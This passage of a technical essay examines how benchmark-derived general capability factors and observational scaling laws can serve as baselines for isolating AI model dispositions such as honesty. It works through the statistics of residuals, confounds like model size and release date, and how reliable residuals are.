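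The result shows that the order of the best models depends heavily on which influences the analyst removes, and their residuals will depend on the same choices. It does not follow that nearly all the leading models were lucky, because some contributors have better training data and methods, and their models may deserve their scores. Hardy and colleagues say that contributor differences are noise only for someone who wants to know the effect of architecture.

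The specific factor for IFEval is especially relevant to dispositions. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Its specific factor had no dependable relation to model size, but was 1.82 units higher for models tested with a chat template, the formatting that marks which text is the user's instruction. The general factor was 0.22 units lower for the same models. We would expect this pattern if training models to follow instructions changed what they tend to do without making them more capable. However, the template also changes how the test presents its questions, so the format could explain some of the difference.

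## Predicting new benchmarks from a few factors: observational scaling laws

If a general factor is more than a summary of the benchmarks used to extract it, it should help predict scores on other benchmarks. Researchers who forecast AI progress have tested this with observational scaling laws, curves that predict performance on a task from factors extracted from existing models' scores. These curves can also serve as a baseline for residuals, although their developers had a different purpose.

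An ordinary scaling law predicts performance from compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. It usually has the form

log(error) ≈ a − b log(compute)

If b is 0.1, ten times as much compute cuts the error by about a fifth. Developers fit the line to small models and extend it to the large one they plan to train. This works very well when the error is the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) reports that Held predicted the loss of a 25-billion-parameter model to within 0.2%, extrapolating 300 times beyond the largest earlier run. Benchmark scores are harder to predict, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still calls reliable prediction of them a challenge. This is partly because every model family, such as the three sizes of Llama-2, has its own values of a and b, and most families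 have only three to five members, too few to fit a dependable line.

### From benchmark scores to a new task

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, proposed a way to put all model families on one curve. They hypothesized that all models share a few underlying capabilities, and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities.

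They start from a score matrix and extract its first three principal components. Model i's score on benchmark j is then approximately

x_ij ≈ γ_j · S_i

where S_i is the model's position on the three components and γ_j holds the benchmark's three weights. Within a family f, these positions rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute C:

S_i ≈ θ_f log C_i + ν_f

Here θ_f is the rate at which the family converts compute into capability, and ν_f is its starting point. Finally, an S-shaped curve connects the components to accuracy y on a new task, which makes the logit of accuracy a straight line:

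logit(y_i) ≈ β · S_i + α

The researcher estimates β and α from models with scores on both the original benchmarks and the new task. Compute appears only in the middle equation, so the method can predict the performance of models such as GPT-4, whose developers have not disclosed how much compute they used.

Component scores have no natural unit, so Ruan and colleagues convert them into the compute that a reference family would need to do equally well. They chose Llama-2. For Llama-2 models, β · S + α is close to a straight line w log C + b, and solving that line for compute gives

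log(equivalent compute) = (β · S_i + α − b) / w

When models reason step by step on the mathematics test GSM8K, the published equation has w = 2.04 and b = −5.53, with compute in units of 10²¹ operations. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, has a value of 0.81 for β · S + α, which corresponds to an accuracy of 69%. Its equivalent compute is therefore about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 56 times its actual training compute. Ruan and colleagues suggest that Phi models look so efficient because the training figure leaves out the compute used to generate their synthetic training data.

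A model's compute equivalent depends on the task. When models answer the same questions without reasoning step by step, Phi-2's equivalent falls to about 6 × 10²³, less than half its value with step-by-step reasoning. A compute-equivalent score is easier to understand than a component score, but it isn't a universal measure of a model's capability.

### Testing the predictions on stronger models

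The panel had 77 base models from 21 families. Base models are trained to predict text but not further trained to follow instructions. The eight benchmarks were MMLU, ARC-C, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, GSM8K, TruthfulQA, HumanEval and XWinograd, a multilingual test. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance and the first three about 97%. Within families with consistent training methods, the first component rose almost linearly with log compute, with an R² above 0.9. The fit was generally weaker for the other two components.

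Ruan and colleagues then fitted their curves to weaker models and tested them on stronger ones. In most experiments, they fitted the curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama-2 and held out the other 30. This test is stricter than holding out models at random, because a curve can do well on a random sample by interpolating between similar models.

Earlier researchers had called some of the new tasks "emergent", meaning that small models score near chance and larger ones suddenly do well. These tasks included unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and multiplying two-digit numbers. With dozens of models instead of a handful, the sudden jump became a steep but smooth curve, and the components predicted the stronger models' scores much better than compute did. For arithmetic, Ruan and colleagues made prediction harder by fitting only to models below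 a quarter of the usual compute limit and removing GSM8K from the inputs. The method did less well on transliterating words into the phonetic alphabet. Ruan and colleagues think their benchmarks may not cover the skills this task needs.

They also predicted how well models work as agents, which take many actions in a row to complete a task. They used chat models and held out the best 10% on each of two agent benchmarks. The curves, fitted to models that scored more than ten points lower, closely predicted GPT-4's scores on both benchmarks and Claude 2's on one. HumanEval, the programming test, had the largest weight for both benchmarks. The result is impressive, but the test set had only a few models. When they held out 20% on one of the benchmarks, the predictions were somewhat too low.

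Ruan and colleagues' best protection against overfitting was to test their equations on models that didn't exist yet. They published the fitted equations in May 2024, and by 1 September they had collected 20 newer base models, including Llama-3.1-405B, which was far larger than most of the original panel. The equations predicted the new models' scores on the emergent tasks well, and more accurately than predictions based on compute. Ruan and colleagues described the predictions for GSM8K without step-by-step reasoning as "a bit off".

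These equations predict a model's score on one task from its scores on other benchmarks, so the model must already have been built and tested. The September check therefore showed that the relations between benchmarks had stayed much the same for four months. It did not show that anyone could foresee how capable the next models would be, but a baseline for residuals needs only the stable relations.

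### TruthfulQA as an ingredient of capability

One of the eight inputs was TruthfulQA, so a test of truthfulness helped define the capability scale. This matters little for forecasting, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to subtract capability from a truthfulness score.

Suppose training makes a model more honest and raises its TruthfulQA score by eight points, while its other scores stay the same. A plain average of the eight benchmarks rises by one point, although the model is no more capable. Using that average as the baseline would subtract part of the gain in honesty from the result. The remedy is to leave the target benchmark out when extracting the components, as Ruan and colleagues did with GSM8K.

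The effect is probably small in their analysis because they centred the scores but did not standardise them. Benchmarks with widely spread scores therefore dominate the components. In their published table, the standard deviation is about 6 percentage points for TruthfulQA and 18 for HellaSwag. TruthfulQA contributes only about 2% of the total variance, so three components could explain 97% of the total and still explain hardly any of the variance in TruthfulQA. A high overall percentage is weak evidence that the baseline fits the benchmark we care about.

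The early fall in TruthfulQA scores as models grow also appears in this panel. Pythia-70M, a tiny model that scores at chance on MMLU, gets 47.5% on TruthfulQA, while Llama-2-70B gets 44.9%. In the fitted equations, a higher TruthfulQA score raises the predicted score in step-by-step mathematics but lowers it in unscrambling words. Neither weight seems to describe how truthfulness itself affects these tasks.

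### Why good predictions don't identify abilities

Ruan and colleagues describe their components as general capability, reasoning and programming, but the predictions don't depend on these labels. Substituting the first equation into the third reduces the method to a weighted sum of benchmark scores inside an S-shaped curve. Rotating the components, as with the factors in the previous section, would change them but leave the predictions identical if β were adjusted to match.

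The weights can be strange even when the predictions are accurate. In the equation for three-digit subtraction, XWinograd has by far the largest weight, 34.3, and WinoGrande has a weight of −8.0. These weights are not good evidence that multilingual reading is the main ability behind subtraction or that common sense hinders it. Because scores on different benchmarks mostly rise together across models, many combinations of scores predict a task about equally well, and the fitting procedure picks one of them. Ruan and colleagues also tried an extraction method that allows only non-negative weights, and it produced different components that also rose smoothly with compute. Kearns compares principal components with latent factors on this point, but accurate prediction alone doesn't show what either of them represents.

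Forecasting also treats the variation that interests a residual analyst as error. The three equations use a model's family only to convert compute into capability, so two models with the same component scores get the same prediction on every task, regardless of who trained them.

A less accurate baseline can be better for finding dispositions. Suppose two developers' models have identical component scores, but one developer trains its models to be more cautious. On a test of refusal, the equation predicts a rate of 60% for both, but the cautious developer's models refuse 70% of the time and the other's 50%. A forecaster could reduce these ten-point errors by giving each developer its own constant. The residuals would then no longer show the 20-point difference between the developers, which may be the most interesting result in the table for someone studying dispositions.

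### Later tests on agents and reasoning models

Most models in the 2024 study are now obsolete, and none was a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem at length before answering. *Sloth* (2024), a later paper, uses different inputs. It predicts benchmark scores from a model's size and amount of training data, using latent skills that all model families share. It also extends the approach to models that use extra compute while answering.

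Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, backtested forecasts on 38 models by repeatedly fitting curves to earlier releases and predicting the scores of later ones. They extracted the first component without using the target benchmark. Predictions from that component alone had a typical error of 6.8 percentage points, compared with 8.0 for Chatbot Arena ratings, 10.2 for compute and 14.6 for release date.

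They then forecast agents' scores for January 2026. Many leading models lacked the benchmark scores needed to compute the component, so they predicted Arena ratings from release dates and agent scores from those ratings. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, they expected 54% with a simple setup and 87% with the best available tools. Pimpale and colleagues had worried that reasoning models would make their forecasts too low, but the higher forecast was about six points above the 80.9% that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. That error is no larger than those in their backtest.

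Later work also seems to support the link between ordinary benchmarks and agent performance. *APTBench* (2025) tests base models on skills that agents need, and its scores correlate with the finished models' scores on SWE-bench Verified. *PACE* (2026) argues that agent scores should be predictable from selected questions in cheaper benchmarks, because both kinds of test require planning, writing code and checking results.

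Compute has been a less stable predictor. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used thousands of models to estimate the score that only the best 2% exceed at each level of training compute. They fitted this boundary to one period and tested it on the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The test was fairly easy, since a flat line that ignored compute missed by only 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for their curve. In mathematics, however, the boundary kept rising as newer models scored higher with the same compute. A score expressed in "Llama-2 compute" therefore goes out of date faster for mathematics than for tests of knowledge, and a newer model's residual from such a baseline would include the general improvement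 in training.

The most direct later test of Ruan and colleagues' method comes from Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, and most of the models were reasoning models. Only 23% of the cells had a score. They repeatedly hid half of each model's scores and predicted them from the rest:

| Method | Median error (percentage points) |
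|---|---|
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos's own method, BenchPress | 4.63 |
| Ruan and colleagues' method, using the eight most complete benchmarks | 5.94 |
| Ruan and colleagues' method, after filling in the whole matrix | 12.17 |

BenchPress combines an average level for each model and each benchmark with two other factors. Its advantage over Ruan and colleagues' method comes partly from gaps in the data, because BenchPress can use every score a model has, while the older method needs a nearly complete set. Zeng and Papailiopoulos still recommend the older method for predicting the scores of a model stronger than any in the panel.

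Reasoning models were easier to predict than others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of 27 of the newer models, up to GPT-5.1, using only data from models released earlier and a few of the new model's own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Part of this drop is automatic, because known scores count as errors of zero. Still, the relations between benchmarks appear to hold for reasoning models.

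All 133 benchmarks had positive loadings on the first component. The two-factor model had filled in most of the matrix used to compute these loadings, which exaggerates the agreement among benchmarks, but 131 of them also correlated positively with the component in the reported scores alone. FACTS Grounding, which tests whether answers stick to a given document, and a benchmark listed as "Safety" were among the five with the lowest loadings. Such tests would have low loadings if they depend on dispositions as well as capability, but noisy or inconsistent scoring would also lower their loadings.

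The errors also show roughly how large a residual must be to deserve attention. The median error was 4.6 points, so half of the hidden scores differed from their predictions by more than that, and most of the benchmarks were ordinary tests of capability. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that different testing software alone can shift a score by more than five points. An honesty score five points above its prediction is therefore not unusual.

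## Deciding what the general factor stands for: one ability, model size or release date

Scores on different benchmarks predict one another well, but this correlation could have several causes. The cause determines what we remove from an honesty score when we subtract the general factor. We might be removing a single ability, the combined effect of many separate abilities, or little more than the effect of model size.

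### Rival explanations

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds, "deep" and "contingent". In the deep world, one underlying ability governs a model's performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only increase that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the contingent world, models have many separate abilities, and developers do unrelated work to improve each one because customers want models that are good at many things. The history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else, whereas language models trained to predict the next word in web text overtook specialised systems on many language tasks.

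The two worlds would produce similar benchmark scores. If one developer has ten times another's budget and spends it on separate teams for mathematics, coding and reading, its models will do better in all three, even if no skill carries over from one to another. But the residuals would mean different things. In the deep world, subtracting the general factor removes a model's ability, so what remains could plausibly be a disposition. In the contingent world, the general factor is more like an average of a developer's separate efforts. A developer that works hard on coding and neglects factual knowledge could produce a model with a high general factor and a mediocre truthfulness score, which would give it a negative residual on truthfulness even if it never lied.

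Epoch AI counts its small second component as slight evidence for the contingent world. It thinks developers' spending on specialised training data, such as practice environments for particular industries, might be stronger evidence, although this training may also improve performance elsewhere. It also suggests finding an unusual benchmark that hasn't leaked into training data and checking whether scores on it still follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what a model's training data contained, so they can't tell what is unusual for it. A more convincing test would be to train copies of one model on coding alone and see which other scores rose.

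Psychologists have argued about a similar question since Spearman's time. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson pointed out that a general factor can arise without any general ability. Suppose performance depends on a large number of small, independent elements, and each test draws on a random selection of them. If test A draws on a fraction p_A of the elements and test B on a fraction p_B, they will have about p_A p_B of the elements in common. Their correlation is this overlap divided by the square root of the product of their variances, which are proportional to p_A and p_B:

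r_AB = p_A p_B / √(p_A p_B) = √p_A × √p_B

The one-factor equation predicts exactly this pattern if each test's loading is √p. The four benchmarks in the introduction, with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, could draw on 81%, 64%, 49% and 36% of the elements.

For a language model, the elements might be small skills such as keeping track of who did what in a passage or answering in the requested format. The general factor is then the total of the elements, and a residual shows whether a model is better at the elements in one test than at the rest. Those elements could include a tendency to tell the truth, but also familiarity with multiple-choice questions.

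Another explanation, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, is mutualism. In this theory, abilities start out unrelated but help one another grow. In a simple version, each ability ends up at

x_i = K_i + m × (sum of the other abilities)

where K_i is the level it would reach alone and m is the strength of the help. With four abilities, unrelated values of K and an m of 0.2, any two abilities correlate at 0.67. The first principal component explains 75% of the total variance, the same share as the single factor that Haznitrama and colleagues found in current benchmarks. Under mutualism, subtracting the general factor can remove too much. If a model refuses harmful requests more reliably because it understands them better, part of its tendency to refuse is in the general factor and will be missing from its residual.

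*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* notes that under theories like these, the general factor is a statistical summary of the scores, not a single capacity that causes them. A strong factor doesn't show whether such a capacity exists. Ilić and Gignac point out that benchmarks are much more reliable than tests on people, partly because models can answer hundreds of questions without getting tired. The median reliability of their 12 tests was 0.97, compared with perhaps 0.75 to 0.80 for human tests in practice. Correcting for measurement error would raise the average correlation between tests to about 0.6 for humans and about 0.75 for language models, closing nearly half the gap. They also leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning what models have learned from extensive relevant training.

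The general factor may be a proxy for something we can look up, such as a model's size or release date. *From Parameters to Performance* (2025) found that benchmark performance correlated most strongly with size and release date. Release date is partly a proxy for the amount of training data, which rose from about 1 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) for the first LLaMA model to about 15 trillion for Meta's later ones.

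A correlation between the general factor and model size is hard to interpret, because a factor that stands for one underlying ability would also correlate with size if larger models have more of that ability. It is more informative to remove the effect of model size or release date from the scores and see how much of the general factor is left.

### Removing model size

Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between their general factor and the number of parameters, so size accounted for roughly a quarter of the variance in the factor. Models improved more slowly above 10 billion parameters. Maimon and colleagues found a noticeable correlation with size for only one of their eight factors, which they labelled truthfulness and instruction-following. That correlation was 0.72 and was mainly due to one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their varimax rotation would have diluted any correlation between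 size and a general factor, so their results are weaker evidence than they seem against the idea that the general factor is a proxy for size.

Kearns makes the most detailed case that the general factor is a proxy for model size. He analyzed the scores of 4,395 models from the later version of the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult multiple-choice problems. The subtasks range from spotting sarcasm to tracking objects as people swap them. All the correlations between subtasks were positive, ranging from 0.11 to 0.93 with an average of 0.64. In a factor analysis with five factors, the first explained 72% of the common variance. An S-shaped curve based on model size explained 47% of the variance in models' positions on that factor.

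Kearns also removed size from each subtask. He fitted the curve

expected score = c + (1 − c) · σ(a(log n − b))

where n is the number of parameters, c is the score expected from guessing, and a and b set the steepness and position of the curve. Size explained 52% of the variance on a subtask about humorous misspellings of names, but only 12% on one about working out who is lying. He then subtracted the expected scores and correlated the residuals. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first eigenvalue fell by a fifth, from 11.70 to 9.34. If size were the only reason that scores correlate, the average correlation would have dropped to about 0 and the eigenvalue to about 1.

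In fact, 0.48 is what we would expect if size were one of several causes of a real general factor. Suppose one factor produces an average correlation of 0.64, and size explains 47.4% of that factor and affects scores only through it. Removing size leaves 52.6% of the factor's variance. The variance that two benchmarks share falls from 0.64 to 0.337, and each benchmark's total variance falls from 1 to 0.697. The new correlation is

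0.337 / 0.697 ≈ 0.48

The match is partly luck, since Kearns used rank correlations and extracted more than one factor. But his figures fit a general factor partly caused by model size at least as well as they fit one that is simply model size.

In Kearns's defence, the number of parameters is a crude measure of scale. Two models with 7 billion parameters can have very different amounts of training data, and that difference would stay in the residuals and keep them correlated. Ruan and colleagues' first component followed training compute closely within many model families. Removing compute might therefore lower the correlations more than removing size did, but we can't tell by how much from Kearns's analysis.

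His own proposal is a "structured capabilities model", which makes size a cause of the factors:

capability = w · log(size) + deviation

transformed score = loadings × capabilities + error

The transformed score is the logit of the score after correcting for guessing. Each factor has its own w, so some capabilities can grow faster with size than others. The largest factors in this model explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance, so none dominated the way the first factor did in the plain analysis. Kearns concludes that including size shows the general factor to be "illusory".

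This conclusion doesn't follow, because the structured model differs from the plain one in both the logit and the inclusion of size. Kearns also fitted a model with the logit alone, which makes it possible to separate the two changes:

| Scores | Size in the model | Common variance explained by the largest factors | R² of those factors with size | RMSEA (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | 72%, 16% | 0.474, 0.419 | 0.088 |
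| Logit | No | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.534, 0.372, 0.385 | 0.062 |
| Logit | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.379, 0.554, 0.416 | 0.068 |

The logit split the dominant factor, since the split appeared before size entered the model. A general dimension could still exist, because Kearns let his factors correlate and it could survive in those correlations, as in Burnell and colleagues' results. The new factors are also still related to size. One has an R² of 0.554 with size, higher than the 0.474 that made the original factor suspect.

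Adding size also made the absolute fit slightly worse, as the RMSEA column shows. Kearns relies instead on the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2d − 2 ln(L)

Here d is the number of quantities the model estimates and L is the likelihood of the data under the model. A lower AIC is better, and adding size reduced it from 222,038 to 218,743. This is good evidence that size helps account for the scores. But the two models had the same number of factors, and neither had an explicit general factor, so the comparison doesn't test whether one exists. To test that, Kearns would need to compare a bifactor model in which size influences the general factor with a model that has no general factor.

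He also tested how well the structured model predicts new tasks. He left out each subtask in turn, estimated capabilities from the other 18, related them to the lowest 80% of scores on the missing subtask, and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured model and 1.473 for principal components, the method behind Ruan and colleagues' scaling laws. The structured model did better on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.637). One subtask about working out when someone was free to go somewhere accounts for 70% of the total difference. Comparing the two methods subtask by subtask is a more sensitive test, but with Kearns's published prediction errors it is still inconclusive (p ≈ 0.18).

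Predicting the missing scores from size alone gave an average error of 3.561, more than twice that of either other method. If the dominant component were just a proxy for size, size should have predicted the scores about as well as the components did. A model's scores on other benchmarks evidently contain a lot of information about its capability that its size does not.

Controlling for model size alone is therefore a poor way to isolate a disposition such as honesty. If a truthfulness test has a loading of 0.8 on the general factor, that factor accounts for 64% of the variance in its scores. With Kearns's R² of 0.474 for size as a predictor of the general factor, controlling for size would remove less than half of that 64%. General capability would still account for 34% of the original variance, almost as much as the 36% that is unrelated to the general factor and might include honesty.

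### Removing release date

Developers of leading commercial models rarely publish parameter counts, so Zhu used release dates. The data came from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026. Zhu analysed 96 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Zhu saved a plan with four hypotheses and numerical thresholds about an hour before capturing the data, but only made it public afterwards.

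Parallel analysis supported one factor, but Zhu extracted three because a single factor would account for all the common variance by definition. The first factor's share was 74.5%, well above the 50% threshold. An S-shaped curve based on release date explained about half the variance in models' scores on that factor (R² = 0.505).

To remove the date, Zhu fitted a straight line to each benchmark and kept the residuals:

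r_j = z_j − (β_0j + β_1j × date)

The first factor's share of common variance in these residuals was 59.6%. The fall of 14.9 percentage points was just short of the 15-point threshold, so Zhu reported the hypothesis as not met. The 95% interval for the fall runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are compatible with both no fall and a very large one. Zhu had chosen the threshold after misreading Kearns's thesis as showing that adjusting for size cut the first factor's share from 72% to 41%, and the paper corrects the mistake.

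The size of the fall also depends on which models are in the panel. With one row for each of 89 base models, it was 24.1 points. Among 58 models with known training compute, the fall was 16.5 points after removing the date, but only 9.3 after removing both date and compute. Zhu suggests that this is because newer models also use more compute. That overlap could explain why removing compute as well makes little difference, but not why it makes the fall smaller. A likelier reason is that the measure is the first factor's share of the variance, which can rise even as that factor's own variance shrinks, if the smaller factors shrink proportionally more.

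*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* gives a clearer result, though from only 19 models. It removes a straight-line time trend from scores on five benchmarks. The trend explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark, with MATH scores rising by 34 points a year and MMLU scores by 9. Removing it lowered the first component's share of total variance from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations between the detrended benchmarks were still positive, averaging 0.71. Newer models are better at nearly everything, but models that score well for their release date on one benchmark also tend to do so on the others.

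Zhu acknowledges that release date stands in for everything that improves over time, including data, algorithms and post-training, so adjusting for it removes genuine progress. An honesty residual from a date baseline compares a model with others of about the same age. A model that is unusually capable for its age will therefore tend to have a positive residual on any test that rewards capability, whether or not it is unusually honest.

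### Two tests of whether a benchmark adds something new

Zhu's main question was whether benchmarks of economically useful work measure anything different from the rest. The four benchmarks of this kind were GDPval, which compares models' output on professional tasks; Terminal-Bench v2.1, which tests work in a computer's command line; and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, which test customer-service tasks that use software tools. We can use Zhu's methods to ask the same question about honesty benchmarks.

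After removing the effect of release date, Zhu first used a structural method to check whether the economic benchmarks formed their own factor. Parallel analysis kept only one factor for all 12 benchmarks, so the hypothesis of a separate economic factor failed. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded at least 0.50 on the same one. But AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test that penalises made-up answers, loaded 0.69 on it, higher than τ³-Banking at 0.54 and τ²-Bench at 0.50. Even if this factor is real, "economic" may be the wrong name for it. The estimates were also imprecise, with an interval of 0.10 to 0.78 for τ²-Bench's loading.

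Zhu's other method was to leave out one economic benchmark at a time and predict its scores from the other 11, using either their plain average or three factors. To keep the test fair, Zhu re-estimated the factors each time without the models whose scores were being predicted. With ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the weights small, the average explained 77.1% of the variance and the three factors explained 80.8%. The squared error fell by 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055. Predictions clearly improved for three of the four economic benchmarks, but the interval for the fourth, τ²-Bench, included zero.

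The gain is real but small. Three factors also improved predictions for seven of the other eight benchmarks, by slightly more on average, so the gain isn't specific to economic work. The predictors for each economic benchmark included the other three. Zhu did not run the harder test of leaving out all four at once, which would show whether they contain information the academic benchmarks lack.

The result also depends on the prediction method. Using three factors instead of the average increased the squared error by 0.23 with random forests and 0.18 with gradient boosting, which both combine many decision trees. These increases are several times the gain under ridge regression. The tree methods were already less accurate, and 96 configurations are few for methods that have to learn the shape of a relation from the data. I expect them to do better with one good predictor than with three noisy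 ones. But the plan hadn't specified a method, so the case for extra structure depends on a choice Zhu made later.

The first of the three factors alone explained only 11% of the variance in the economic benchmarks, compared with 77% for the plain average. Rotation had divided general ability among correlated factors, and Zhu's scoring weights probably removed much of what each factor shared with the others. The first factor in a rotated solution can therefore be a bad baseline measure of general capability, even if it has the largest share of common variance.

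The structural and predictive tests gave different answers because they have different standards. For parallel analysis to keep a second factor in the original scores, its eigenvalue had to exceed 1.57, and the actual value was 0.91. The predictive test only requires an improvement large enough to distinguish from zero. Zhu recommends that designers of new benchmarks run both:

1. Remove release date from every benchmark, fit a factor model with correlated factors to the residuals, and check whether the new benchmark separates from the general factor.
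2. Predict the new benchmark from several factors in the other benchmarks, re-estimating the factors for each group of held-out models, and check whether this is more accurate than using the average score.

In Zhu's interpretation, a benchmark that passes both tests measures something new. One that passes only the predictive test shares some structure with the other benchmarks beyond the general factor, and one that passes neither measures only overall progress.

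The last interpretation is too strong for honesty benchmarks. Suppose one has nothing in common with benchmarks of mathematics, coding and knowledge. It can't form a common factor by itself, because that takes at least two benchmarks, and extra factors from the other benchmarks can't help to predict it. It would fail both tests because it measures something new. Zhu recognises part of the problem and says that a benchmark for something the others don't cover needs outside evidence. We would need several honesty benchmarks with different formats before we could learn much about dispositions from either test.

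### A weaker factor after reasoning models?

The general factor could also change as developers change how they build models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* divided its panel into four periods and calculated the first component of MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval in each:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
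| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The paper's explanation is that in 2023 most developers improved their models in the same way, by making them larger and training them on more data, so all skills improved together. Developers later began to specialise, and from September 2024 reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek R1 had a larger lead on hard mathematics and science than on easier tasks.

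This is plausible, but four models are too few to establish it. In the paper's simulations with seven models and four benchmarks, the first component of purely random data explained 64% or more of the variance one time in 20. With four models it would do so more often. Parallel analysis didn't support a second factor in any period or combination of benchmarks that had enough data to test. When the author added models in order of release without discarding earlier ones, the first component kept explaining more than 90% of the variance. However, the large gap between old and new models would hide a recent change.

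The better evidence comes from the two middle periods, which have seven models each. With GPQA Diamond added as a fifth benchmark, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77% between them. The models within each period were released only months apart, so a shared time trend can't explain much of this.

It could still happen without any specialisation. Suppose five benchmarks correlate at 0.9, which gives a first component of 92%. In each benchmark, 0.9 of the variance comes from general ability and 0.1 from everything else. If the next group of models is half as spread out in general ability, the variance from that source falls to a quarter, or 0.225, while the rest stays at 0.1. The correlation becomes

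0.225 / (0.225 + 0.1) ≈ 0.69

and the first component explains 75%, close to the 77% that the paper found. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, so strong models may well have been bunching together near the top of the older tests.

The paper also interprets the residuals left after removing the first component as evidence of specialisation, with models gaining one skill at the expense of another. Seven of the ten correlations between residuals were negative, with an average of −0.24. But removing a first component with nearly equal loadings makes each model's residuals add up to about zero, so a high residual on one benchmark has to come with low ones elsewhere. With five benchmarks, that alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The positive correlations are more interesting because they go against this tendency. MATH and GPQA Diamond correlated at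 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53. However, the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 in the earlier middle period to 0.13 in the later one, so it is not stable.

If models have only bunched together, a given increase in general ability still adds the same number of points to a truthfulness score, so a baseline from older models should remain usable until scores approach the maximum. If reasoning models have specialised, the same increase adds a different number of points, and the old baseline would give them residuals on truthfulness because they are better at mathematics than at recalling facts.

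## Computing a residual, with Epoch AI's index as the worked case

To compute a residual, a researcher needs a target benchmark, such as a test of honesty, and a panel of models with scores on both the target and several other benchmarks. The procedure has six steps:

1. Leave the target out and estimate each model's capability from the other benchmarks.
2. Fit a line or curve that relates scores on the target to capability.
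3. Use it to predict each model's score on the target.
4. Subtract the prediction from the actual score.
5. Divide by the standard deviation of the residuals, so that residuals on different benchmarks are on the same scale.
6. Attach an interval that covers the uncertainty in both the score and the prediction.

Suppose 60 models have taken an honesty test with 400 questions, and the fitted line is

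predicted score = 60% + 8 points × g

where g is capability in standard deviations. A model with a g of 1.5 has a predicted score of 72%. If it actually scores 78%, its residual is +6 points. If the residuals in the panel have a standard deviation of 5 points, its standardised residual is 1.2.

A score of 78% on 400 questions has a standard error of about 2.1 points, and the line is uncertain by about 1.2 points at this level of capability. Together they give the residual a standard error of √(2.1² + 1.2²) ≈ 2.4 points, so its 95% interval runs from about 1 to 11 points.

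A standardised residual of 1.2 is not remarkable, since about one model in nine would have one at least that large. But the interval excludes zero, so the residual would probably still be positive on 400 new questions of the same kind. In a small panel, it is also wise to fit the line without the model being assessed, because an unusual model pulls the line towards its own score.

### Leaving out the target

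If the capability estimate includes the target, the target partly predicts itself. The clearest example is a set of five benchmarks that have nothing to do with one another. Each has a variance of 1, so their sum has a variance of 5, and each benchmark correlates with the sum at

1 / √5 ≈ 0.45

Their average has the same correlation. A researcher who used it as the baseline would appear to explain 20% of the variance in each benchmark, even though no general factor exists.

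The effect also matters when the benchmarks are related. If five benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.73, the median that Epoch AI found, each one correlates at 0.89 with the average of all five but at 0.82 with the average of the other four. The residual contains 22% of the benchmark's variance in the first case and 33% in the second, so including the target removes about a third of the variance that we wanted to study.

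The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one capability score per model. Epoch AI found that the index's correlations with individual benchmarks ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90, and noted that strong correlations are expected because the index uses each of these benchmarks as an input.

For a single model, the problem is worse with fewer scores. In the earlier TruthfulQA example, an average of eight scores absorbed an eighth of the gain in honesty. An average of four would absorb a quarter, and an average of 20 a twentieth.

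### How reliable a residual is

A residual is less reliable than the score it comes from, because subtracting the baseline removes real variance and leaves the measurement error behind. We can work out by how much. Let the score have a variance of 1 and a reliability of r, so that 1 − r of the variance is error. A baseline that correlates ρ with the score explains ρ² of the variance and leaves 1 − ρ² in the residual. If the baseline has no error of its own, it can't explain any of the error in the score, so all of that error ends up in the residual. The part of the residual that is not error is then

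(1 − ρ²) − (1 − r) = r − ρ²

and dividing by the variance of the whole residual gives its reliability:

reliability of the residual = (r − ρ²) / (1 − ρ²)

| Reliability of the score | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.44 | Impossible |
| 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

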